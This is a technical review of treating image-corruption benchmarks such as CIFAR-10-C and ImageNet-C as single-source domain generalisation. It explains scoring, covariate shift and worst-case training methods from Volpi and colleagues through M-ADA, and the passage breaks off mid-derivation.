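# Single-source domain generalisation as a framing for robustness to image corruptions

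## Domains, corruptions and the claim that connects them

An image classifier trained on clean photographs often mislabels the same kinds of object when they appear in fog. Sensor noise, camera shake, snow and heavy compression cause similar errors. Computer vision researchers call these changes common corruptions. Nobody designs them to fool a model, and the image's correct label should stay the same. Part of the literature treats the problem as a case of single-source domain generalisation, in which a model learns from one distribution of data (the source domain) and then has to work on other distributions (the target domains) from which it has seen no data. Clean photographs are the source, and foggy photographs are one of the targets.

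*PAPT++* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this framing. It takes the clean training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, as its single source and treats each corruption strength in the matching test set, CIFAR-10-C, as a target domain. Its baseline is ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises average loss on the source data and makes no provision for any other distribution. For a ResNet-18, a modest convolutional network, trained this way, it reports 75.9% accuracy at the mildest strength and 59.9% at the strongest.

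The vocabulary of domain generalisation matters because theory, training methods and test rules come with it. Most of these were developed for other kinds of shift, such as the change from photographs to sketches, and they apply to fog only if fog resembles those shifts in the relevant respects. Identifying those respects requires the definitions.

### What counts as a domain

*Domain Generalization*, a survey by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), defines a domain as a joint probability distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. This distribution factors as $P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$. For photographs, $P(X)$ describes how often each possible picture occurs, and $P(Y\mid X)$ describes how likely each label is for a given picture. Any difference in either factor, however small, makes two domains different.

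In domain generalisation, the learner gets labelled data from $K$ source domains, each with its own distribution. It must return a model with the lowest possible error on a target domain whose distribution differs from all of them. Zhou and colleagues trace the problem to a 2011 paper by Blanchard and colleagues about sorting cells in blood samples. Each patient's data followed a slightly different distribution, and nobody could collect data from every new patient in advance. But a learner could compare data from several past patients to find patterns that hold across patients.

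When $K=1$, there are no other source domains to compare. Zhou and colleagues describe the single-source setting as one that assumes homogeneous training data, sampled from a single domain. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, another survey (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021), reproduces a bound from Blanchard and colleagues on the difference between the error measured on the source domains and the average error over all the domains that might turn up. Some terms of that bound shrink only as the number of domains grows, so many domains of moderate size generally give a tighter guarantee than one domain with the same total number of examples. In this analysis, adding more clean photographs is no substitute for adding a second domain. The derivation also assumes that source and target domains are drawn at random from a common population of domains, and a single clean training set is a sample of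 size one from that population. Something else has to supply the missing variation, such as data augmentation (training on altered copies of the source images) or an explicit assumption about how far a target may lie from the source, as in worst-case training.

In domain adaptation, a related problem, the learner can use data from the target domain. Someone adapting a classifier to fog tunes it on foggy photographs, usually without labels, whereas someone working on domain generalisation must finish the model without any foggy photographs. In intermediate settings, the model adjusts itself to unlabelled test images as they arrive.

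### Building the corrupted test sets

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built the standard tests in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. To make ImageNet-C, they applied 15 corruption algorithms, each at five severities from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong), to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. This produced 75 corrupted versions of each photograph. The algorithms fall into four families, and each family also has one extra corruption that doesn't count towards the main score.

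| Family | Standard corruptions | Extra corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Most of the corruptions imitate a physical cause. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, impulse noise can come from bit errors, and frost represents ice crystals on a lens. The diamond-square algorithm generates the fog as a random cloud-like texture, which is different for each image. So even a single corruption at a single severity is a random operation, not a fixed filter. The images are also stored as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a picture from the Gaussian-noise set carries a trace of JPEG compression.

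CIFAR-10-C applies the same treatment to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists 19 corruptions for the CIFAR version, because it includes the four extras, and 15 for ImageNet-C. An average over CIFAR-10-C can therefore cover 15 or 19 types, and a reader comparing two papers has to check which.

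Hendrycks and Dietterich say that networks should not train on the benchmark's test corruptions, though they allow other distortions, such as uniform noise, along with the usual cropping and mirroring. They supplied the four extra corruptions so that researchers could tune their settings without using the main fifteen. *BIRD* (2025), which is about passing robustness from one network to another, instead trains the teacher networks on the standard corruptions and uses the four extras as the held-out test for the student networks. The "unseen" corruptions in that test include speckle noise, although the teachers trained on three other kinds of noise.

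### Scoring a model

Hendrycks and Dietterich define the corruption robustness of a classifier $f$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\; P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big).$$

Corruption robustness is how often a classifier still gives the original label $y$ when a corruption $c$, drawn from a set $C$, is applied to an image $x$ drawn from the clean distribution $D$. Ideally, each corruption would be weighted by its frequency in the world. This definition measures average performance, whereas research on adversarial examples, which are images altered on purpose to cause a mistake, considers the worst small change that anyone can find for the particular model.

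Raw error rates are awkward to average, because some corruptions are much harder than others. The benchmark's main score therefore divides by the errors of a reference model, AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error and its mean are

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c .$$

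Papers usually print corruption error and mCE as percentages, and lower is better. In an invented example with only two corruptions, a model misclassifies 20% of the brightness images, where the baseline misclassifies 40%, and 72% of the glass-blur images, where the baseline misclassifies 80%. The model's corruption errors are 50 and 90, its mCE is 70, and its plain average error is 46%.

The published figures for ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, illustrate the effect of dividing by AlexNet's error. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean ImageNet photographs and AlexNet 43.5%, so ResNet-50's error rate is 55% of AlexNet's. Its corruption error for fog is 66 and its mCE is 76.7. The 66 means that its error rate on foggy pictures is about two thirds of AlexNet's, not that it misclassifies 66% of them, so its relative advantage is smaller in fog than on clean images. Another score,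 the relative mCE, subtracts each model's clean error before dividing, and so measures how much accuracy a model loses under corruption. ResNet-50 scores 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded in 2019 that the newer networks were more accurate but hardly more robust. Their conclusion applied to the networks of that time with ordinary training. Among the later methods that Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues collect, the best ResNet-50 result is an mCE of 47.9.

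Papers do not always use the name mCE for the same formula. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) describes mCE as an average of error rates over corruptions and severities, and mentions no baseline. On that reading, the model in the invented case above would score 46 instead of 70 on the same images.

### From a corruption to a domain

With these definitions the translation is short. Let the source domain be $P(X,Y)$ and let $c_s$ be corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Draw a pair $(X,Y)$ from the source, corrupt the image, keep the label. The target domain is the distribution of the resulting pairs,

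$$P_{c,s}=\text{the distribution of }(c_s(X),\,Y).$$

The model's accuracy on this target is $P(f(c_s(X))=Y)$, the quantity inside the expectation that defines corruption robustness. Corruption robustness is therefore exactly an average of accuracies over a family of target domains. Any corruption that changes the joint distribution at all yields a valid target domain under the definition of Zhou and colleagues.

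This definition is so permissive that it leaves the number of domains open. ImageNet-C could count as 75 targets, and CIFAR-10-C as 95 if its extra corruptions are included. Xu and colleagues pool all corruption types at each severity, which gives five. In detection, *Boosting Single-domain Generalized Object Detection via Vision-Language Knowledge Interaction* (2025) uses the Cityscapes training set of street scenes as the source and corrupted versions of the validation set as the unseen targets. In Zhou and colleagues' table of the field's datasets, most rows list a number of domains (for example, four for photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), but the rows for artificial corruptions have a dash. The grouping doesn't affect average accuracy, since every combination of type and severity has the same number of images, but it does matter for accuracy on the worst domain. The 59.9%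 at the strongest severity is an average over corruption types, so accuracy on the hardest type must be 59.9% or lower.

Treating corruptions as domains does not by itself guarantee anything about performance. Wang, Lan and colleagues give a classic bound for two-class problems: the error on a target is at most the error on the source, plus twice the total variation distance between the two input distributions, plus a term for disagreement between the two labelling rules. Total variation runs from 0 to 1 and is close to 1 when some rule can tell the two sets of images apart nearly every time, which is possible if every image in one set has visible noise. The bound then allows any error rate, even though a person would call the two sets nearly the same. A useful claim that corrupted images are "close" to clean ones therefore needs a different measure of distance.

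Reading a corruption benchmark as single-source domain generalisation takes several further things for granted.

One assumption is that the source is homogeneous and clean. The definition in Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues requires that the training distribution contain none of the test corruptions. But a large photograph collection comes from many cameras on many days, and some of its pictures very likely contain mist or motion blur. To the extent that they do, the supposedly unknown domain is a sparsely sampled part of the known one.

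The corruptions must also be absent from everything else that shapes the model, including its augmentations and any component pretrained on other data. This is harder to guarantee than it was in 2019. For example, the method of Xu and colleagues generates additional training images with Stable Diffusion v1.5, which was trained on a very large set of captioned images. Clean CIFAR-10 is still the only labelled source, but the classifier also learns indirectly from the generator's training data.

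In single-source domain generalisation, target data may not be used to train models or to choose among the trained ones. Xu and colleagues use CIFAR-10-C for neither. Papers on domain generalisation differ in their rules for choosing a model, and some of those rules are less strict.

The framing also assumes that $P(Y)$ is the same in the source and target domains. This is easy to overlook because the construction enforces it. Every target image is a corrupted copy of a source-type image, so the target has the same objects in the same proportions. For fog, the domain $P_{c,s}$ describes fog added to photographs taken on a clear day, whereas real fog occurs in particular places, seasons and hours, and people and vehicles behave differently in it.

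Finally, the labels have to survive. That assumption has two readings, and the benchmark guarantees only the weaker one.

### A kept label is not an unchanged P(Y|X)

Papers commonly classify corruptions as covariate shift. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) sets out the strict definition, in which $P(X)$ changes between source and target while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) uses the same definition, and Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues place common corruptions in this category. The benchmark keeps each image's original label, but this does not guarantee that $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same.

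Suppose the source consists of two clean pictures, a handwritten "1" that turns up 60% of the time and a handwritten "7" that turns up 40% of the time. A classifier can get every case right. Now apply a blur so heavy that both pictures become the same grey smear $z$. Every image has kept its label: 60% of the smears carry the label 1, and 40% carry the label 7. But the input is always $z$, and

$$P(Y=1\mid X=z)=0.6,\qquad P(Y=7\mid X=z)=0.4 .$$

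A classifier that always answers "1" is right 60% of the time, and no classifier can do better, because the image no longer contains the information that distinguished a 1 from a 7. Neither better training nor a million labelled smears from the target domain would help.

Whether $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed here depends on whether $z$ also occurs among the clean pictures. If $z$ is also how the clean "1" looks, as with a blur that wipes out the bar of the 7 but leaves the upright stroke alone, then $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed, because $z$ was a "1" with certainty on the source and is a "1" with probability 0.6 on the target. If $z$ never occurs among the clean pictures, the source distribution does not define $P(Y\mid X=z)$, so there is nothing to compare the target's value with. This second case is probably the usual one for noise and strong blur, since no clean photograph matches the corrupted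 one pixel for pixel. Calling such a shift covariate shift therefore relies on some ideal labelling rule rather than on the training data. That rule is roughly what a careful person would say about any picture, which for $z$ is that it could be either digit.

In general, the best accuracy anyone can reach on the target domain is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\max_{y} P\big(Y=y\mid c_s(X)\big),$$

the average, over corrupted pictures, of the probability of the likeliest label. A corruption that can be undone exactly leaves this ceiling where it was for clean images. One that merges pictures with different labels lowers it. Dividing by a baseline does not bring it back. If AlexNet erred on half of the smears in the example, a perfect classifier with its unavoidable 40% error would still score a corruption error of 80, and a reader might take that for a weakness of the model.

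It is less clear how often this happens in the real benchmarks. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that fog tends to hide an object's class more than a change of brightness does, and they describe the severities as running from negligible to "pulverizing". A slight change of brightness can hardly lower the ceiling on accuracy, but the strongest blur on a CIFAR-10 picture, which is only 32 pixels wide, may well lower it. Part of the fall from 75.9% to 59.9% could come from a lower ceiling, and the rest is a failure to generalise. The accuracy figures alone do not show how large each part is.

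*Adaptive Domain Generalization for Digital Pathology Images* (2023) observes that research on covariate shift no longer insists on an equal $P(Y\mid X)$. Corruptions count as covariate shift in this loose sense, but that does not justify relying on a theorem whose proof needs the strict condition. One of the two lines of theory that Wang, Lan and colleagues review for domain generalisation does need it, because it assumes that the labelling rule is the same in all domains.

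### How strongly the surveys make the connection

Zhou and colleagues write that single-source domain generalisation is "closely related" to the study of robustness under image corruptions, and list datasets of artificially corrupted images among those used in the field. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues go further in the 2024 version of their survey, calling corruption robustness a "sub-problem" of single-source domain generalisation.

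The stronger statement, that corruptions are target domains, is true by definition, because any altered distribution counts as a target domain. But it doesn't follow that a method which helps with sketches will also help with noise, and that is what someone choosing a training method wants to know. "Closely related" is vaguer but seems to better describe how people actually work. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* tests the same augmentations on both kinds of shift but puts them under separate headings, with PACS and OfficeHome (collections of photographs and artwork) as the domain-generalisation benchmarks and corrupted CIFAR and ImageNet pictures in a different category. Even Xu and colleagues, who do treat severities as domains, name PACS and two similar collections as their single-source benchmarks and add CIFAR-10-C as a further test of "corruption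 generalization".

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues concede that the two fields evaluate robustness differently. Each corrupted image in ImageNet-C has a clean counterpart, so a fall in accuracy on foggy pictures measures only the effect of the fog. PACS has 9,991 images in four styles, and its sketches are not copies of its photographs. Xu and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 with ordinary training on the PACS photographs averages only 33.65% accuracy on the paintings, cartoons and sketches. That figure reflects the change of style as well as any other differences between the collections, such as poses, backgrounds and the balance of classes.

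The metrics also differ, because corruption scores track how performance changes with the severity of the corruption, while a domain shift such as photograph to cartoon has no graded severity to track. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues add that work on corruption robustness does not select models by their results on images from the target distribution. They contrast this with domain generalisation, where that practice exists but is contested.

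Their list omits a difference that may matter more than any on it, which is that the corruptions are public code. Anyone can run the fog algorithm over a whole training set in an afternoon and get as much labelled target data as they like, whereas nobody can write down the function that turns a photograph into the sketch an artist would have made of it. A sketch domain stays unseen until someone collects sketches, but the fog in ImageNet-C stays unseen only as long as researchers follow the rule against training on it and nothing close to it enters the training data in another way.

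## Training against the worst nearby domain: Volpi and colleagues, 2018

Training on a single source domain guarantees nothing about performance on a target domain unless something limits what the target can be. Suppose a classifier separates photographs of cats and dogs with 95% accuracy, and the target is the same photographs with the two labels swapped. This target is a valid domain because any joint distribution over images and labels counts as one. The classifier's accuracy on it is 5%. No training method avoids this problem, because a classifier with accuracy $a$ on the source has accuracy $1-a$ on the swapped target, so the lower of the two is never above 50%. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, state that nobody can generalise to arbitrary test domains, and that researchers therefore assume some structure in the set of possible domains.

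Requiring corruptions to keep each image's label doesn't rule out the swap, because a transformation could repaint every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat while leaving the recorded labels unchanged, which would produce the same swapped target. A useful restriction has to limit how far the images may move, or which transformations may move them. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) limits the distance.

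### A ball around the source

Their method is a form of worst-case training. It looks for the model with the lowest expected loss on the hardest distribution near the source:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sup_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\theta;(X,Y))\big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\ell$ is its loss, $P_0$ is the source distribution and $\rho$ is the radius of the region, or ball, around $P_0$. Setting $\rho=0$ gives ordinary training. The only guarantee is that if the real target lies inside the ball, the model's expected loss on it cannot exceed the worst-case value. Later papers call the method ADA or GUD.

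Everything then depends on the distance $D$. Total variation is of little use, because visible noise on every image already pushes it close to its maximum. Volpi and colleagues use a Wasserstein distance, the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability from place to place, like earth. Two distributions can have no image in common and still be close, provided that each image has only a short way to travel. The cost of moving an image $x$ with label $y$ to an image $x'$ with label $y'$ is

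$$c_\theta\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\tfrac12\big\|g(\theta_f;x)-g(\theta_f;x')\big\|_2^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\}.$$

The function $g$ gives the output of the network's last hidden layer, a list of numbers (features) that the final layer turns into class scores. The weights that produce these features are $\theta_f$. Volpi and colleagues measure distance on features rather than pixels so that large visible changes count as small when the content stays the same. A grey digit and the same digit in colour differ at nearly every pixel, but a well-trained network may give them similar features.

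Because changing a label has infinite cost, every distribution in the ball has the same class proportions as the source. Corruption benchmarks meet this condition by construction. The swapped target, however, still has a finite cost. Suppose the only feature equals 0 for every cat and 4 for every dog, and the two classes are equally common. Reaching the swapped target means moving the cat-labelled images from 0 to 4 and the dog-labelled ones from 4 to 0, at a cost of $\tfrac12\cdot 4^2=8$ per image. Moving both groups to the midpoint costs only $\tfrac12\cdot 2^2=2$ per image. A ball of radius 2 therefore contains a target on which no classifier that reads this feature can beat 50% accuracy. This is the feature-space equivalent of the blur that made a 1 and a 7 look the same. So $\rho$ has to stay well below the cost at which classes merge, and the method's guarantee covers a corruption only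 if that corruption lies within the same limit.

### From distributions to single images

Nobody can search through all the distributions in the ball directly. Volpi and colleagues replace the hard limit with a price $\gamma$ per unit of distance, so that the inner problem becomes

$$\sup_P\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;(X,Y))]-\gamma D_\theta(P,P_0)\big\}.$$

A high price keeps the worst distribution near the source and a low price lets it wander, so a large $\gamma$ plays the part of a small $\rho$. The gain from this step is that the problem splits into a separate one for each image. By a known duality result, the expression above equals the source average of

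$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;(x_0,y_0))=\sup_{x}\big\{\ell(\theta;(x,y_0))-\gamma\,c_\theta((x,y_0),(x_0,y_0))\big\}.$$

Volpi and colleagues call $\phi_\gamma$ the robust surrogate loss. It is the loss on the hardest altered version of $x_0$, minus a penalty for the alteration.

A one-dimensional case shows the size of the effect. Let the loss rise with a slope of 0.8 as the feature moves a distance $d$, let the cost be $d^2/2$, and let $\gamma=2$. The objective then changes by

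$$0.8\,d-2\cdot\frac{d^2}{2}=0.8\,d-d^2,$$

which is largest at $d=0.4$. At that point the loss has gone up by 0.32 and the price is 0.16, so the linearised objective rises by 0.16. For a general slope $s$, the hardest point lies at a distance $s/\gamma$ and the objective rises by $s^2/(2\gamma)$. With many features the gradient takes the place of the slope, so that roughly

$$\phi_\gamma\approx\ell+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\,\|\nabla_z\ell\|_2^2,$$

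where $z$ stands for the features. The expansion printed in the main text of the paper has $1/\gamma$ where this one has $1/(2\gamma)$, which would make the rise 0.32. The proof in the appendix does arrive at the factor of two. The slip has no effect on the experiments, because the algorithm never uses the expansion.

The expansion does show that worst-case training penalises a loss that is steep around the training images. For the usual softmax loss, the gradient is the difference between the final layer's weight vector for the correct class and the average of all the classes' weight vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model assigns. This difference shrinks to zero as the probability of the correct class approaches one, so the penalty falls mainly on images that the model classifies wrongly or with low confidence. Ridge regularisation, by contrast, pulls all weights towards zero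 regardless of the data.

The approximation is good only while $\gamma$ is large compared with the curvature of the loss. If the slope in the example grew at a rate of 1.2, the hardest point would lie at $0.8/(2-1.2)=1.0$ instead of 0.4, and at a rate of 2 or more the second-order approximation would have no peak. The paper's theorems therefore require $\gamma$ to exceed a bound on the curvature. But many of its experiments use $\gamma=1$, and some go down to $10^{-6}$, where the condition could hold only if the final layer's weights were almost zero. With so small a penalty, the number and size of the search steps probably limit how far an image moves.

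The algorithm alternates between two phases. It first trains the model normally for a number of updates. It then takes images from the training set, changes their pixels by gradient ascent on the loss minus the penalty for movement, and adds the altered images to the training set with their original labels. After $K$ rounds, it finishes training on the enlarged set. In the digit experiments, each round had 100 model updates and 15 gradient ascent steps on the pixels. Later rounds can start from images altered in earlier rounds, so an image can move further in total than one round would allow.

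Volpi and colleagues describe the procedure as heuristic. As a shortcut, their update rule differentiates the loss at the hard image but omits the distance term, even though the distance also depends on the weights.

### Digits and road scenes

For the first experiment, Volpi and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on black. They tested it on four other collections of digits: SVHN (photographed house numbers), MNIST-M (MNIST digits over coloured backgrounds), SYN (computer-generated digits) and USPS (handwritten digits from postal codes). These are the accuracies, in per cent, with $\gamma=1$:

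| Test set | ERM | One round ($K=1$) | Four rounds ($K=4$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 28.3 | 28.4 | 33.5 |
| MNIST-M | 54.8 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| SYN | 40.6 | 41.8 | 44.1 |
| USPS | 78.9 | 77.8 | 76.8 |

Several rounds improve accuracy on the three collections that look least like MNIST, though accuracy on house numbers remains poor. Volpi and colleagues also report that measuring distance in features worked better than measuring it in pixels, and that the method beat dropout, a common regularisation technique, on the same three collections.

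The method lowers accuracy on USPS. The paper's appendix gives results for 44 combinations of $\gamma$ and $K$, and the USPS average is below the ERM figure in all of them. Most of the losses are no larger than the spread between training runs, and all 44 comparisons share one baseline, which may have been slightly high by chance, but the losses are consistent enough to take seriously. Volpi and colleagues suggest that USPS digits look so much like MNIST digits that a search for the worst case never reaches them. The formulation allows such losses because it only bounds the loss everywhere in the ball. Near the source, ordinary training may already be well below that bound, so the method can raise the loss there to reduce it further out. If corruptions behave the same way, the method should bring gains at high severity and small losses at low severity, and an average over the five severities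 could hide the losses.

Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, trained on the whole MNIST training set, and the 2018 method no longer did worse than ERM on USPS, scoring 81.9% against 81.2%. But its gains over ERM elsewhere shrank to 2.6 points on SVHN and half a point on each of MNIST-M and SYN.

Choosing $\gamma$ is also difficult. Held-out MNIST digits can't guide the choice because they come from the source domain, and target images may not be used. Volpi and colleagues acknowledge that this setting "cannot be properly cross-validated", so they trained seven models, with $\gamma$ running from 1 down to $10^{-6}$, and for each test image used whichever model was most confident. They compared this ensemble with one of seven ordinary models. The $\gamma$ ensemble did better than single models in several of the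 tests, though again not on USPS. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a domain generalisation algorithm is incomplete without a strategy for model selection. The ensemble does provide a strategy that uses no target data, but it relies on confidence being a good guide for unfamiliar images, which is far from certain.

The choice of $\gamma$ made little difference in these experiments. With two rounds, accuracy on SVHN stays between 29.9% and 32.7% for values of $\gamma$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$, and runs at a single setting vary by about as much. That is reassuring for anyone choosing a value, but it also suggests that $\gamma$ was not really controlling how far the model's robustness reached, which is its role in the theory.

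The second experiment is closer to weather corruptions. It uses SYNTHIA, a collection of simulated road scenes in several places and conditions, and the task is to label every pixel as road, car, building and so on. Volpi and colleagues trained on 900 images from one place in one condition, such as a highway in fog, and tested in other places under five conditions (dawn, fog, night, spring and winter). The score is mean intersection over union, which divides the area where the prediction and the truth agree on a class by the area that either covers, then averages over classes.

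With highway scenes as the training source, the method outperformed ERM in all 50 combinations of training condition, test place and test condition. Training on the highway in spring, it raised the score from 16.0 to 19.4 in the fog of a New York-like city, and from 21.2 to 26.5 in the fog of an old European town. Results were more mixed when the training scenes came from the New York-like city. With that city's spring scenes as the source, the method did worse than ERM in nine of ten tests, and the score in the European town's fog fell from 27.0 to 21.9. Changing only the place where the training images came from was therefore enough to reverse the result in that fog test.

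All of these tests change the location along with the weather, so a lower score in fog reflects both the fog and the different streets.

### Do corruptions lie inside the ball?

Volpi and colleagues could not test on CIFAR-10-C, which appeared a year later, although others have since run their method on it. The construction of the corruption benchmarks does make one thing easy. Pairing each clean image with its own corrupted copy is a permissible way of moving the source onto the target, since the labels match, and the true distance can only be smaller than the cost of this pairing:

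$$D_\theta(P_{c,s},P_0)\;\le\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|g(\theta_f;c_s(X))-g(\theta_f;X)\big\|_2^2 .$$

Anyone with a trained network and the benchmark can compute the right-hand side for fog at severity 3 and find a radius that is certain to include that corruption. This would be a check after the fact, because it uses the corruption itself. The 2018 paper doesn't report these distances for its own test sets, so we don't know which of those targets were inside the ball either.

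The answer also would not carry over from one network to another. Multiplying all of a network's features by 10 and dividing the final layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes every squared distance 100 times as large. A radius of 1 that included the fog before may then exclude it. The value of $\rho$ is meaningful only for a particular set of weights, and those weights change throughout training.

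The more a network's features react to noise, the farther it places noisy images from clean ones. So the corruptions most likely to fall outside a given ball are the ones that disturb this particular network most, which are also the ones it most needs to train on. Training might gradually correct this, because the same radius takes in more noise as the features become steadier. But the algorithm finds hard images by gradient ascent on the loss, and nothing steers that search towards noise or fog in particular. A full solution of the worst-case problem would cover every direction inside the ball, while the algorithm finds only a limited number of bad points. Only an experiment can show whether training on those points also helps with fog.

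### Naming the transformations instead

One can also define the unseen shifts by listing the operations that may produce them. Volpi and Murino took ten operations from standard image software, including changes of brightness, contrast, colour and sharpness, each at one or more strengths, for a total of 211 combinations. A shift is a sequence of these combinations, applied in the same way to every image. Sequences of three give about 9.4 million possible shifts. They searched for the sequence that gives a model its lowest accuracy, either at random or with an evolutionary algorithm that recombines the most damaging sequences found so far. During training, they repeated the search at intervals and added the worst sequence found each time to the list of augmentations.

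Their MNIST results put this beside the 2018 method (accuracy in per cent, with the last two rows using the list of operations):

| Training | Clean MNIST | Worst sequence found | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.3 | 12.2 | 36.5 | 59.0 | 47.7 | 81.2 |
| Feature-space ball (2018) | 99.2 | 17.7 | 39.1 | 59.5 | 48.2 | 81.9 |
| Random sequences | 99.3 | 92.7 | 39.5 | 75.1 | 60.3 | 83.2 |
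| Searched sequences | 99.3 | 97.7 | 48.9 | 81.6 | 62.2 | 84.0 |

The worst-sequence column is the most relevant to corruptions. Simple changes of colour and contrast, which leave a digit readable to a person, reduce the ordinary model's accuracy to 12.2%. Training against the feature-space ball raises this only to 17.7%, so in practice the ball did not cover these changes. This comparison favours the last two methods, which trained on the same family of operations. The other columns are fairer because no method trained on those collections, and there training on random sequences alone does much better than training against the ball on MNIST-M and SYN. However, MNIST-M differs from MNIST mainly in colour and background, so a list of mostly colour operations was already well matched to it.

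Volpi and Murino acknowledge that nothing in their optimisation problem ensures that a digit stays recognisable after a sequence of operations. They rely on using mild operations and short sequences.

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, generalise the idea. They write a shift as a function $G(x,\delta)$, where $\delta$ sets its type and strength, and minimise the loss at the worst $\delta$ for each image. With $G(x,\delta)=x+\delta$ and a small limit on the size of $\delta$, this is standard training against adversarial examples. For rotations, $\delta$ is an angle. Nobody has a formula for snow, so they train an image-translation network on two collections of unlabelled pictures, one without snow and one with it, and use it as $G$. The two collections need not show the same scenes. They report gains of up to 30 percentage points over baseline methods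 on parts of ImageNet-C. But training the translation network requires pictures with snow, and if those come from the test corruption, the method is no longer being tested on an unseen corruption.

The 2021 paper by Robey and colleagues applies the same idea to domain generalisation. Each domain $e$ has images $G(X,e)$, and the problem becomes

$$\min_f\;\max_e\;\mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(G(X,e)),Y\big).$$

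This assumes that each label has the same probability given $x$ as given $G(x,e)$. The blur that merged a 1 and a 7 violates this assumption. Where it holds, Robey and colleagues look for the model with the lowest loss on the underlying data among those whose predictions do not change under $G$. They learn $G$ by comparing several training domains. On tissue images from different hospitals, this method reached 94.8% accuracy, against 73.3% for ERM, and the learned $G$ did better than ready-made augmentations such as changes in brightness and contrast. With a single source, there are no other domains to compare, so $G$ has to be obtained another way.

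For the corruption benchmarks, the public code could serve as $G$, with $e$ specifying a corruption and its severity, but training against the worst $e$ would break the rule against training on the test corruptions. Following that rule means choosing other operations that are known in advance to preserve the labels, and hoping that the robustness carries over to fog and noise. The feature-space ball needs only a radius, with no list of operations or example images of the corruptions, but nobody can tell from the radius alone whether the ball includes foggy images.

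## Nineteen corruptions treated as unseen domains: M-ADA, 2020

*Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (Qiao, Zhao and Peng, 2020) is an early paper that tests worst-case training on a corruption benchmark and explicitly calls the corruptions domains. Qiao and colleagues train on the clean CIFAR-10 images and test on CIFAR-10-C, which they describe as providing "19 unseen testing domains". Each corruption type, including the four extra types, is one domain with five severity levels.

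M-ADA (meta-learning based adversarial domain augmentation) keeps the search for hard images that Volpi and colleagues introduced in 2018. It adds an auto-encoder, which pushes the generated images further from the source, and a meta-learning step, which changes how the classifier learns from them.

### Close in features, far away in pixels

The 2018 search alters an image's pixels to raise the classification loss, and charges a price for any movement in the network's features. Qiao and colleagues argue that this price keeps the generated images too near the source to stand in for a very different domain. Their own search maximises

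$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(x^+)\;-\;\alpha\cdot\tfrac12\|z-z^+\|_2^2\;+\;\beta\,\|x^+-V(x^+)\|^2 ,$$

where $x^+$ is the altered image and $z$ and $z^+$ are the features of the original and the altered image. The first two terms come from the 2018 method. The third is new, and Qiao and colleagues call it the relaxation term.

$V$ is a Wasserstein auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. In the digit experiments, it compresses the 3,072 numbers in an image to 20. An extra training term makes the codes follow a chosen distribution. Because $V$ is trained only on source images, it should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image lies outside the source domain. Suppose the black background behind a white 7 is changed to a coloured one. A good classifier's features change little, so the second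 term stays small. But $V$ was trained only on black backgrounds and rebuilds the image poorly, so the third term is large and the search favours this image.

Training then runs as follows:

1. Train $V$ on the clean images and freeze it.
2. Alter training images by gradient ascent on the expression above and keep their labels. The result is a generated domain.
3. Retrain $V$ with the generated images, which should push the next generated domain away from this one too.
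4. Take a trial step on the clean images, from the current weights $\theta$ to $\hat\theta=\theta-\eta\nabla\mathcal L(\theta;S)$.
5. Measure the loss of $\hat\theta$ on every domain generated so far, then update $\theta$ with the gradient of the clean loss plus these losses.

Steps 4 and 5 are the meta-learning. For a small step size $\eta$, the loss on a generated domain $S^+$ after the trial step is roughly

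$$\mathcal L(\hat\theta;S^+)\approx\mathcal L(\theta;S^+)-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L(\theta;S)\cdot\nabla\mathcal L(\theta;S^+).$$

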